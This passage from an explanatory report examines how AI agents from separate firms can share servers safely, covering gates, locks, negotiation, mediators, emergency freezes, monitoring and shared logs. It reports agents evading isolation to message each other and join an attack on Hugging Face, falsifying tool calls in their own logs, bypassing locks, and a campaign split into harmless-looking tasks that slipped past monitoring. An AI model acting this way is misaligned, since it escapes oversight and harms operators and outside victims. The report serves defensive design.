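| Lock first | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Check at commit | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Agents without coordination produced an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. Locking prevented most errors but saved almost no time, because agents began by reading widely and soon ended up waiting for each other's locks. These deadlocks occurred an average of 0.81 times per trial, and each one forced an agent to undo its work and start again. Checking for conflicts at commit caused an average of 0.95 restarts per trial and processed 1.83 times as much text as running the agents in turn.

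The last method, CoAgent's own, ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected work. In the canary pair, the second agent corrected one setting and finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the change that triggered it. The software itself undoes and reorders changes that arrive in the wrong order, and it delays irreversible actions, such as payments, until higher-ranked agents have finished.

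These notices worked far better than most of the halt signals that Munirathinam tested. The agents misjudged a notice in only five of 100 trials. One likely reason is that a notice helps an agent finish its task, whereas obeying a halt signal means abandoning it. The software also prevents an agent from completing its task until it has dealt with its notices. But all the agents used the same DeepSeek model and worked through tools that declared what they changed. Agents from different developers might do worse.

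On the ten servers, the agents can plan without locks as long as a gate checks the count at the moment of removal. If the gate blocks a removal, the patching agent only has to choose another time. CoAgent's method is less suitable for enforcing the minimum of eight, because customers might notice the failure before the software could restart a removed server.

### Agents that watch shared state

Agents can also avoid clashes by watching what others do in a shared document, without locks or messages. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent wrote the outline of a small web application, and up to five others filled in the missing parts. The shared document was stored as a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure that automatically merges simultaneous edits so every copy ends up the same.

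To claim a part, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that the name is still there. Pugachev's proof that two agents can never both succeed assumes that all edits have arrived by then. But the paper gives 50 milliseconds as the median delay, and 5% of edits take more than 200, so two agents could occasionally claim the same part. The system also releases a claim after 120 seconds if the agent appears to have crashed. If the agent is only slow, this could go wrong in the same way as the 15-minute reservation.

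In 600 runs, Pugachev compared agents working in parallel with agents working sequentially on six applications. The parallel agents finished a tic-tac-toe game 21.1% sooner, and a registration form and a text editor about 7% sooner. They took 29% to 39% longer on a timer, a dashboard and an algorithm visualizer. Across all six, parallel work was 13.1% slower.

On the three applications where parallel agents were slower, they wrote 82% to 189% more code. Pugachev argues that coordination worked well because parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six applications, but a user still has to wait longer for those three. The extra code might be useful, or it might come from agents duplicating each other's work, and the experiment doesn't show which.

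All the edits merged successfully, but some of the merged code contained duplicate definitions or incompatible parts. After inspecting 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5% to 10% had such conflicts. The same paper gives rates of 20% for simple applications and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average to 5% or 10%, so the true frequency is unknown.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating agreement between copies as correctness. For example, every copy of a shared table could agree that six servers are working, even if that is two fewer than the company needs.

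Later work gives better results for agents that work separately and combine their changes at the end. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system by Geng and Neubig that gives each coding agent its own copy of the files and checks the changes when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3%. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly worse than a single agent at 57.2%. This approach works for code, but the company cannot give each agent its own copy of ten live servers.

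### What no gate can catch

A gate can't check effects that it can't detect and nobody has declared. If updating a shared component on server 3 also restarts a service on server 5, the gate might approve the loss of one server and the company would lose two. *CoAgent* gives a real example in Kubernetes, where one command can set off further automatic changes. CoAgent therefore relies on whoever builds a tool to declare everything the tool reads and writes.

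It can be just as hard to see what an agent has read. CoAgent cites S-Bus, a system that reconstructs agents' reads from network traffic but could not detect 74% of them on a set of software-repair tasks. A check at commit that missed those reads could approve an action based on outdated information.

A gate can also fail when two developers use different names for the same thing. If the patching agent's developer calls a machine "server 3" and the cost agent's developer lists it by its network address, a program that compares their declarations finds no overlap. The participation agreement should specify names as well as definitions, and the company should test both with real requests.

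Finally, an agent may avoid the gate. Some of Cursor's agents updated the shared file without acquiring the lock. OpenKedge's temporary credentials make this harder, but only if the company withdraws every permanent credential that gives the same access. On the rented servers, the hosting firm's staff will always have another way in, so the contract has to specify when they may use it and require them to report each use.

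### What MCP and A2A provide

Many agents already use one of two common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools, data and services (Jones, 2026, *MCP Is Growing Up*). Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to give tasks to another.

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP removes sessions, so the protocol no longer keeps a continuing connection between an agent and a tool server (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change list). A server that needs to keep information between requests gives the agent an identifier, called a handle, which the agent includes in later requests.

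A reservation number could be such a handle. The patching agent could ask for two places, receive a number and include it when it asks to take a server out. But the company would have to decide what the number means, how long it lasts and what happens when it expires. The main changes in the new version cover areas such as routing, authorisation and extensions, but not reservations or conflict detection. Qian and colleagues observed that MCP doesn't specify what should happen when two agents call the same tool at once.

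GitHub (2026) says that removing sessions makes MCP services easy to expand. An operator can run several copies of a tool server and let any of them answer a request. If each copy kept its own list of reservations, two copies could reserve the same place, so the operator would need a single shared record that is updated one reservation at a time.

Qian and colleagues say A2A has a different gap because it assumes that one agent has the authority to assign tasks and settle disagreements, which is not the case when the agents belong to independent organisations. They have an interest in saying so because they offer MPAC to fill the gap.

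Both protocols can still carry the messages needed for coordination. The hosting firm could receive requests for updates through A2A and put its gate inside the MCP server that controls the machines. But the two firms would have to write the reservation rules themselves.

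## Settling conflicts between agents

A gate can reject an unsafe action, but it doesn't choose between two safe plans that cannot both go ahead. The company can settle such a conflict by changing the agents' rules, ranking the agents, letting them negotiate, having a mediator act for them, or asking a person.

| Method | Who needs authority | What the agents must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rules | Whoever sets each agent's thresholds | The range of results that each agent accepts |
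| Fixed priority | Whoever ranks the agents, with a system that can suppress actions | The action that each agent requests |
| Negotiation | Nobody if the agents agree; if they don't, someone has to apply a default | Their offers, but not the objectives behind them |
| Mediator that acts for agents | The mediator, but only over decisions that agents hand to it | Whether each agent delegates |
| Referral to a person | Someone who can change both agents' instructions, or each agent's own user | Both sets of instructions and what each user would lose |

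### Changing the thresholds on the ten servers

The cost agent removes a server whenever average use is below 60%, and the reliability agent adds one whenever it is above 60%, so they undo each other's work. If the company lowered the cost agent's threshold to 50% and raised the reliability agent's to 65%, the current workload would still keep 5.6 servers fully busy.

| Working servers | Average use | Cost agent | Reliability agent |
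|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | Does nothing | Adds a server |
| 9 | 62% | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 10 | 56% | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Nine and ten servers are now both stable at the same demand, so the agents leave either number alone. The loop could return only if removing one server pushed use from below 50% to above 65%. With *n* servers working, a removal multiplies average use by *n*/(*n* − 1), so there is no loop as long as

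*n*/(*n* − 1) ≤ 65/50

This holds for five servers or more. Under the old rules, the right-hand side was 60/60, or 1, and no number of servers could satisfy the condition.

Small changes in demand also no longer make the agents repeatedly remove and restore the same server. With ten servers running, the cost agent removes one when the work falls below 5 servers' worth. The reliability agent restores it only when the work rises above 5.85 servers' worth.

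Under the new thresholds, if the agents start with ten servers at the current demand, they will keep all ten, although nine would do. Updating two servers at once would push use to 70% and make the reliability agent look for a replacement, so the patching agent should update one at a time. The cost agent also needs to account for the minimum of eight servers. Otherwise, when the work falls below four servers' worth, it will keep requesting removals that the gate refuses.

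This repair doesn't require anyone to overrule either agent while the agents are running. The company only needs the right to set both thresholds. If the agents belonged to different firms, each firm would have to disclose its threshold and agree to move it. The repair also works only if the firms can accept a range of use levels. If customers noticed slower responses above 60% use and the budget didn't allow use below 60%, somebody would still have to choose between response speed and cost.

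### Letting one agent's action stand

Mobile networks often settle conflicts between control programs by rank. As Zolghadr and colleagues describe the method, the operator ranks the programs. When two of them request different values for the same setting, the network applies the higher-ranked program's request and suppresses the other program's requests, either permanently or anew in each decision cycle.

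Priority is quick and always produces a decision, even when no result would satisfy both programs. The programs have to share only their requests, not their objectives. But because the network has no information about what each program would accept, it also suppresses harmless requests.

The energy saver ranked first in the simulation where fixed priority left a violation of about 4%, compared with 0.2% under shared control. Zolghadr and colleagues' settings imply that the energy saver accepted throughput between 30 and 52 megabits per second, while the throughput agent accepted 37 to 59. At 33, only the energy saver is satisfied. Raising throughput to 45 would satisfy both, but the network suppresses the throughput agent's request for an increase because that agent ranks lower.

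The company would lose money in the same way if it ranked the reliability agent first and blocked every removal by the cost agent. Suppose the work falls to four servers' worth one night. Eight servers could handle it at 50% use, well within the reliability agent's limit, but the company would still pay for all ten. A narrower rule would block a removal only if it pushed use above 65%, but to write that rule the company has to know the reliability agent's threshold, which another firm might not want to disclose.

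Some researchers avoid ranking by merging several trained programs into one that doesn't conflict with itself. Zolghadr and colleagues object that this requires retraining, works only for programs trained by a form of reinforcement learning, and gives up the independence of the original programs. Merging would be more suitable for a company that built all its own agents than for one that bought them from three developers.

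### Negotiating over generators and batteries

Negotiation can find a result that suits both sides without either disclosing its objective. Poudel and colleagues tested this with the cost agent and the resilience agent on their simulated electricity network. Each agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, represents an existing control application and uses it as a tool. The application calculates settings and the agent bargains over them:

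1. Each agent asks its application for the settings that best serve its objective, and proposes them. The cost agent wants to run the generators and discharge the batteries, and the resilience agent wants the opposite.
2. A mediator averages the proposals. The first compromise has the generators at half power and the batteries idle.
3. Each agent chooses how far to move towards the compromise. Its application then finds the settings at that distance that harm its own objective least.
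4. The mediator averages the new proposals, giving more weight to an agent that has moved closer.
5. The process repeats until the agents agree or ten rounds have passed.

The researchers compared three versions. In one, the mediator was a language-model agent. In another, a fixed program did the averaging, and its last compromise became the decision if the agents had not agreed after ten rounds. In the third, the agents exchanged offers without a mediator.

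Each agent's reply has a public part, with its proposed settings, and a private part, with its reasoning. The agents never disclose the formula they are trying to minimise or their private constraints. Their offers still reveal some of their priorities. For example, an agent that gives up diesel but keeps its batteries shows that it values the batteries more.

The fixed program calculates an agent's weight as

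weight = (distance from its first proposal to the last compromise) ÷ (distance from its new proposal to the last compromise)

An agent that halves its distance therefore gets a weight of 2. In a simplified example, the only two settings are total diesel output and total battery output, in megawatts. The cost agent starts at (0.6, 0.34) and the resilience agent at (0, −0.34), where a negative number means charging. The average is (0.3, 0). The cost agent then halves its diesel output but keeps its battery output, and the resilience agent moves halfway to the average on both. Their weights are about 1.3 and 2, and the next compromise is about (0.21, 0.03). Diesel output has fallen and the batteries now discharge slightly, so each agent has gained on the setting where the other conceded.

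A weakness of the formula is that two agents bargaining over a single setting always end at the midpoint, however flexible either agent is. They start equally far from the average, on opposite sides. The agent that concedes more gets a larger weight, but its proposal is also closer to the middle, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the server agents used the formula to choose between nine and ten servers, they would get nine and a half.

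An agent could also exploit the formula by opening with an exaggerated demand and then retreating from it, which would look like flexibility. Poudel and colleagues instructed their agents to open with the true optimum for their applications. Another developer's agent might not, and nobody could check because its objective is private.

The researchers ran 20 trials of each version for a single evening hour. They scored each agent from 0, its worst possible result, to 1, its best.

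| Method | Cost agent's score | Resilience agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed program | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the simple average, though the cost agent gained almost nothing from the mediator. Each method led to little diesel use and a modest battery discharge. Direct negotiation reached results where neither agent could gain without the other losing, but they varied more from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues found that adding structure made outcomes more consistent and shared the concessions more evenly, but also made outcomes somewhat less efficient. On average, both agents did better bargaining directly than under the fixed program.

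In the trials the researchers describe in detail, direct negotiation produced an agreement in five rounds and the mediator in nine. The fixed program had not produced one after ten. The resilience agent had reduced its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02, because any further concession would have meant discharging batteries it was trying to charge. The program then applied its own compromise, which it could do because every setting passes through it before reaching the equipment.

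Some authority was therefore present even where the agents seemed free to refuse. The cost agent's instructions also warned that it would lose influence in future if it didn't reach agreement within ten rounds. Both agents used the same model and followed similar instructions. The test shows that such agents can find a good compromise, but it is weak evidence about agents from rival developers.

### Coding agents that can talk

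Negotiating over a design is harder than negotiating over a few numbers. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents each have to add a different feature to the same codebase. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two copies and test both features.

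Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messaging helped the agents avoid editing the same lines and reduced merge conflicts for most models. But it did not significantly raise the success rate, even though agents used up to a fifth of their steps for it.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change but failed because they never discussed the values their code should use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole disputed section itself, including the first agent's part, and went ahead.

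Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example when a direct question got no answer. Successful pairs were more specific, naming files and line numbers or offering the partner two complete plans to choose between. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others, though this may be because better-organised agents plan earlier.

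Khatua and colleagues report, in the version of their paper for an October 2026 conference, that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints as agents, which solved three out of ten. Splitting the work was therefore not the problem in itself.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. CooperBench (2026), the project's own report from May, gives results for GPT-5.5. One agent succeeded on 56% of tasks, and pairs that could fetch each other's code through shared version control succeeded on 51%. Pairs with a lead, who combined both agents' work before submitting it, succeeded on 61%. The five-point difference between one agent and pairs without a lead could be due to chance, but the ten-point gain from adding a lead is unlikely to be.

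Seeing each other's work apparently helped agents more than exchanging messages. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* found that pairs with only a message channel solved 13, a single agent solved 24, and pairs with a lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad solved 31. Without the scratchpad, which the agents used to exchange code, the same teams solved 15. But agents can share too much. With shared version control and no lead, 32% of pairs in the larger test submitted identical code, because each agent had copied the other and one of the two features had disappeared.

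In CooperBench, the agents know they have a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for separate users and may not know about each other. Some pairs of requests need the same code to change in different ways, and others have to fit together through a shared interface. The researchers checked that every pair has a solution that satisfies both users. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 found one.

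| Arrangement | Requests that clash | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| In parallel, with free messages | 20% | 63% |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's full request | 56% | 83% |

Making agents aware of each other and letting them exchange messages freely made no significant difference when their requests clashed. Agents did far better when each received the other's full request and an instruction to solve both, though the pair then used 2.7 times as much computation as one agent. Knowing what the other user wanted therefore helped most, but the power-grid agents were designed to keep that information private. Companies that share a codebase may have to choose between keeping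 their requests confidential and getting code that works together.

Taking turns cost only about 1.2 times as much as using one agent and nearly matched its success. It becomes impractical with hundreds of agents, since each has to wait for the rest. It also gives the second agent a chance to undo the first one's work. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the history of earlier edits, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handovers. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

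For the ten servers, these results favour short, checkable commitments over open conversation. An agreement between the cost agent and the patching agent should name the servers and the start and end times.

### A mediator that acts for the agents

Communication helps least when each agent gains by breaking an agreement. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

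Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed a different remedy, a mediator that agents can let decide for them. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as an additional party that may act in the game only for agents that have sent it a message. The mediator in the power-grid test just suggested compromises, whereas this one acts for the agents, following a rule that everyone knows beforehand.

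The earlier game, in which agents from two firms share a daily allowance for a software service, can be extended with a mediator. If both agents delegate to it, the mediator restrains both, but if only one delegates, it overuses the service on that agent's behalf.

| | Second agent restrains itself | Second agent overuses | Second agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
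| First agent overuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First agent delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the second agent restrains itself, the first agent gets 5 from either delegating or overusing. If the second agent overuses, the first gets 1 from either choice. If the second agent delegates, the first gets 3 from delegating but only 1 from overusing. Delegating is therefore never worse than overusing and sometimes better, and it is better than restraint whatever the second agent does. The same is true for the second agent, so both have good reason to delegate, and each gets 3 when they do.

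Unlike advice to show restraint, delegating to the mediator protects an agent from being exploited, and it doesn't require penalizing, paying or commanding an agent that stays out. However, an agent gains nothing by delegating if it expects the other to overuse, so both could keep overusing.

In the game above, the mediator only needs to know which agents have delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) uses a version in which each agent chooses both its usual action and whether to delegate. The mediator can take all of these choices into account before it acts for the agents that delegated.

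Delegation works only if the firms can't use the service except through the mediator. If a firm gives the mediator one key to the service and keeps another, its agent can benefit from mutual restraint and still overuse the service. Each firm must therefore hand over its only key for the day, or the service must reject requests that come by any other route. The firms also need to trust the mediator to follow its rule, which includes overusing the service when only one of them delegates. That overuse may harm other customers of the service.

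With more agents, some may gain by leaving the mediator together. A rule that discourages each agent from leaving alone may not discourage two agents owned by the same company from leaving together. The number of groups to check roughly doubles with each added agent, from seven for three agents to more than a million for twenty. A person could check all seven groups for the three agents on the servers.

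### When to ask the users

Agents can settle many conflicts without help. If the patching agent agrees to wait an hour, its deployer still gets the updates and the company keeps its savings. But agents can agree at their users' expense, as when the losing agents in Anthropic's programming-language contest abandoned what their users had asked for.

A workable rule is that agents may settle a conflict themselves if every user will still get what they asked for, perhaps later or by another route. Otherwise, they should stop and ask. They should also ask before agreeing to anything that shifts the burden to outsiders, such as the minimum prices that Anthropic's sellers arranged, or that uses powers nobody gave them. The cost agent and the patching agent could both do more if they agreed that seven working servers were enough, but only the company may change the minimum number of servers.

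The question has to go to someone with the authority to decide it, which inside one company means a manager responsible for both tasks. When the agents work for separate firms, neither user can withdraw the other's request, so both have to agree, or the participation agreement has to name an arbiter. Whoever decides needs to see both instructions, what each user would lose under each option, and what will happen if nobody answers. MPAC's conflict records could supply some of this information, since they already identify the parties and the dispute. While the agents wait, they should leave the disputed resource as it is, if that is safe.

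When people are asked too many questions, their answers are of little use. In a 40-session study, *TeamBench* (2026) found that people paired with agents often fell into approving work quickly. Quick approval may be reasonable when the agents' work is good, but it gives little protection against a proposal that should be refused.

The best way to reduce the number of questions is to ask about the cause of a conflict once. Suppose that, under the old thresholds, the cost agent and the reliability agent complete their loop every ten minutes and refer each removal to the engineer on duty. She would receive 144 questions a day, all about the same problem. A program that groups repeated conflicts could instead ask her once whether to change the thresholds, and her answer would become a rule for later cases. The company should give such rules an expiry date, because an answer that suits this month's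 demand may not suit next year's.

The company can also test whether the engineer gives the remaining questions proper attention. It could occasionally send her a staged proposal that she ought to reject, such as an update that would leave seven servers working, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If she approves several of these, the company should cut the number of referrals or give her more time, and until then it should not count her approval as a safeguard.

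## Stopping agents, joining records and testing together

Even with a gate and an attentive engineer, the number of working servers can fall below eight, for example when a machine breaks down during an update. Somebody then has to stop the agents from making the shortage worse. Stopping the wrong thing can prolong the shortage, so the company and the hosting firm should agree in advance on the limits of that person's authority.

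### A narrow power to stop

For the rented servers, the two firms could write a rule that answers five questions.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | The hosting firm, through its gate or its engineer on duty |
| What triggers it? | Fewer than eight servers working for ten seconds |
| What may it touch? | Removals and updates that have not started, including the hosting firm's own; agents may still return or add servers |
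| How long does it last? | Until nine servers are working, or 30 minutes unless a person renews it |
| Who reviews it? | One person from each firm who did not order the freeze, by the end of the next working day |

Suppose the patching agent takes two servers out at 02:00 and expects to return them at 02:20. At 02:05 a third server breaks down, leaving seven working. The gate already refuses new removals. The freeze also cancels removals that the gate has approved but no agent has started, and blocks the direct commands that the hosting firm's staff could use to bypass the gate. At 02:20 the patching agent returns its two servers, so nine are working and the freeze ends.

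If the hosting firm had shut down the patching agent at 02:05, the agent's two servers would have stayed out of service until a person finished or reversed the updates. The shortage would have lasted longer, although the agent had done nothing wrong. Withdrawing the agent's credentials would have had the same effect, because the agent needs them to put the servers back into service.

| Action | What it stops | Main drawback | Servers working at 02:20 | When it is the better choice |
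|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the resource | One kind of action, by every agent | Harmless actions of that kind have to wait too | 9 | The resource is in danger, whatever the cause |
| Withdraw credentials | One agent's access | The agent keeps running and may look for another route | 7 | An agent is bypassing the gate, or somebody has stolen its credentials |
| Shut the agent down | Everything that the agent itself does | Work stays half finished, and programs that the agent started may carry on | 7 | The agent is doing damage in several places |

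The firms can reduce the drawback of withdrawing credentials by issuing separate permissions for taking servers out and for returning them. The hosting firm could then withdraw only the permission to take servers out. It should also test how quickly a withdrawal takes effect, because some systems issue a pass that lasts an hour and don't check it again until it expires.

Unlike a freeze, penalties require someone to decide which agent is at fault. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest that a platform first restrict a colluding agent to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, then remove it for a fixed period, and ban it permanently for repeated or severe violations. These steps need evidence against a particular agent, which the hosting firm is unlikely to have at 02:05.

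The time limit matters because a forgotten freeze would leave the servers without security updates. If the freeze expires while only seven servers are working, the gate's ordinary rule still blocks removals. The review should also check whether the hosting firm tends to order freezes when they suit its own agent.

### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, an exchange used a similar power in a market full of automated traders. It could halt trading but did not control the traders' programs. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

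At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell quickly, were probably the first buyers, and they soon began to resell. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

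In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, less than half of its total, and kept selling until about 2:51. The exchange did not have to identify the program, contact the fund or stop it.

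Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, explains what triggered the pause in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. Traders often leave stop orders, which become sales once the price falls to a set level, and one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange paused trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause it completed no trades, but traders could cancel or change their orders and enter most kinds of new ones. A freeze on the ten servers should similarly let agents revise their plans and return machines.

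Duffy credits the pause with helping the recovery, but he had an interest in defending his exchange, and no one can know what would have happened without it. A fund that tracks the same index recovered shortly after the E-Mini did, although its market had no such pause. This is weak evidence against his claim, because traders who buy in one market and sell in the other keep the two prices close together. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

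The pause also did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but the price still reached one cent at 2:47:54. Duffy believes orders had moved to other venues, which had fewer buyers and no matching restriction. A freeze on the ten servers would have the same weakness if it covered the gate but not the hosting firm's other tools.

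Traders' own safeguards made the fall in individual shares worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had systems that paused after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the risks. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

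The same could happen on the servers if the reliability agent's developer had built it to halt whenever too few machines were working. The agent would stop adding servers just when the company needed them. The participation agreement should therefore list every agent's automatic stops, and the firms should check what happens if all of them trigger at once.

### What separate monitoring misses

During those 14 seconds in 2010, a check on each trader's holdings might have found little unusual. As a group, however, the traders made about 135 trades for every contract they added to their holdings. Under their old thresholds, the cost agent and the reliability agent would similarly make many changes with no net effect, although each agent's log would contain only routine actions.

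Checking each action before it takes effect doesn't solve this problem by itself. The Indian Express describes a basic monitor outlined by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One AI system reviews each action an agent proposes and pauses the run for a person if the action looks harmful. This monitor would probably have approved both actions on the night of the clash, since neither looked harmful alone.

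People can exploit this gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which the group gave to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign from its parts. Anderson also argues that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members, and cites research showing that agents that accept correction individually may not accept it as a group.

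A better-known incident is weaker evidence on this point. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during security evaluations found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this channel and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But OpenAI was not running its monitoring of agents' reasoning in these evaluations, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the incident does not show that monitoring fails.

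It may not even show that separate monitoring would have failed. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually. But OpenAI says its current monitor would have flagged the early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

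Arora is more convincing when he says that no company can see the whole of an interaction between its own agents and another company's. The environment operator can supply some of the missing information without reading any agent's reasoning. On the ten servers, it could monitor how many machines are working, which removals have been approved but not started, and how the number of changes compares with their net effect.

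### Records that show who did what, and when

After a clash, the company and the hosting firm need to know which action caused it. Each has its own records, which the other has little reason to trust. To combine these records, they need verifiable identities, signed logs, a common clock and a duty to report.

A verifiable identity ties each action to an agent and to the organisation responsible for that agent. The deployer can give its agent a secret key to sign every request, and the operator can check the signature with a matching public key. The signature proves that somebody with the secret key made the request, but not which model was running. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, alter or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a banned "Model A" could return as "Model A.1". The firms should therefore hold the deployer responsible and record the agent's version separately.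 Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing foundations that other controls depend on.

Each participant should also log what its agent read, requested and did. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code calculated from its contents, so that an entry altered later no longer matches the fingerprint that follows it. A firm could still alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, so it should send the latest fingerprint to the other firm every hour. The other firm can then tell whether earlier entries have changed without learning anything about their contents.

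Fingerprints can't expose an entry that was false from the start, which is a risk if an agent can influence its own log. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The harness or the operator should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

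The firms also need to check that the logs are complete. The investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, according to the copy of the report published by Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. The two firms could choose 100 actions at random from the gate's log and look for them in the agents' logs. If all 100 appear, the firms can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% are missing.

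Without a common clock, the firms could blame the wrong agent. Suppose the company's log records the cost agent removing two servers at 02:00:02, and the hosting firm's log records the patching agent reading a count of ten at 02:00:04. If both clocks are right, the patching agent received an outdated count. If the hosting firm's clock is three seconds fast, the agent read the count at 02:00:01, when it was still correct.

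If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* seconds, the order of two events is certain only when

|*t*₁ − *t*₂| > 2*e*

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times in the two logs. With clocks accurate to within 0.05 seconds, the firms can put any two events in order if the recorded times are more than 0.1 seconds apart. For closer events, the gate can number the requests as it receives them. The Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them approximately, even though one company held all the records.

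A duty to report lets people combine the records while they are still useful. Information can get lost even within one company. An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. On the rented servers, the agreement could require each firm to tell the other within an hour about any fall below eight, any action that bypassed the gate and any emergency stop.

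The first report should be short. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a full investigation could take weeks or months but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The agreement could likewise require a list of actions and their times within a day, and an explanation of the cause later.

### Privacy and commercial objections

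Firms have good reasons not to share everything their agents record. The logs may contain customers' personal details or employees' messages. They can also reveal when a firm is busy, how it sets prices and what it would accept in a negotiation.

Sharing information can also harm outsiders. Idowu and colleagues note that open price data helps firms check whether their competitors are keeping to a high price. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. A marketplace that gave every seller a live log of the others' actions could similarly make it easier for pricing agents to coordinate on high prices.

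The firms could partly solve this by sharing only the facts needed to put events in order. For the ten servers, these are the agent's identity, the action, the server, the time and the count the agent had read. These facts would be enough to explain the night-time clash. If an agent had ignored a warning, the firms would also need its instructions and reasoning, which each firm could store privately and release only after an incident.

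Another option is to let an outside investigator read the private records without taking them away. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, and the investigators could state whether anything important to their conclusions was missing. But OpenAI chose the period they investigated, and the agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked. The two server firms should agree on the scope of an investigation in their contract, before either has something to hide.

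Firms may also stay silent because a report could cost them money. Competition authorities address this by offering leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel. The contract could similarly reduce the penalty for a firm that promptly reports its own agent's mistake. The incentive would be weaker than in a cartel, where each member fears that another will confess first, because the firm responsible for an accident may be the only one that knows about it.

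### A joint test before admission

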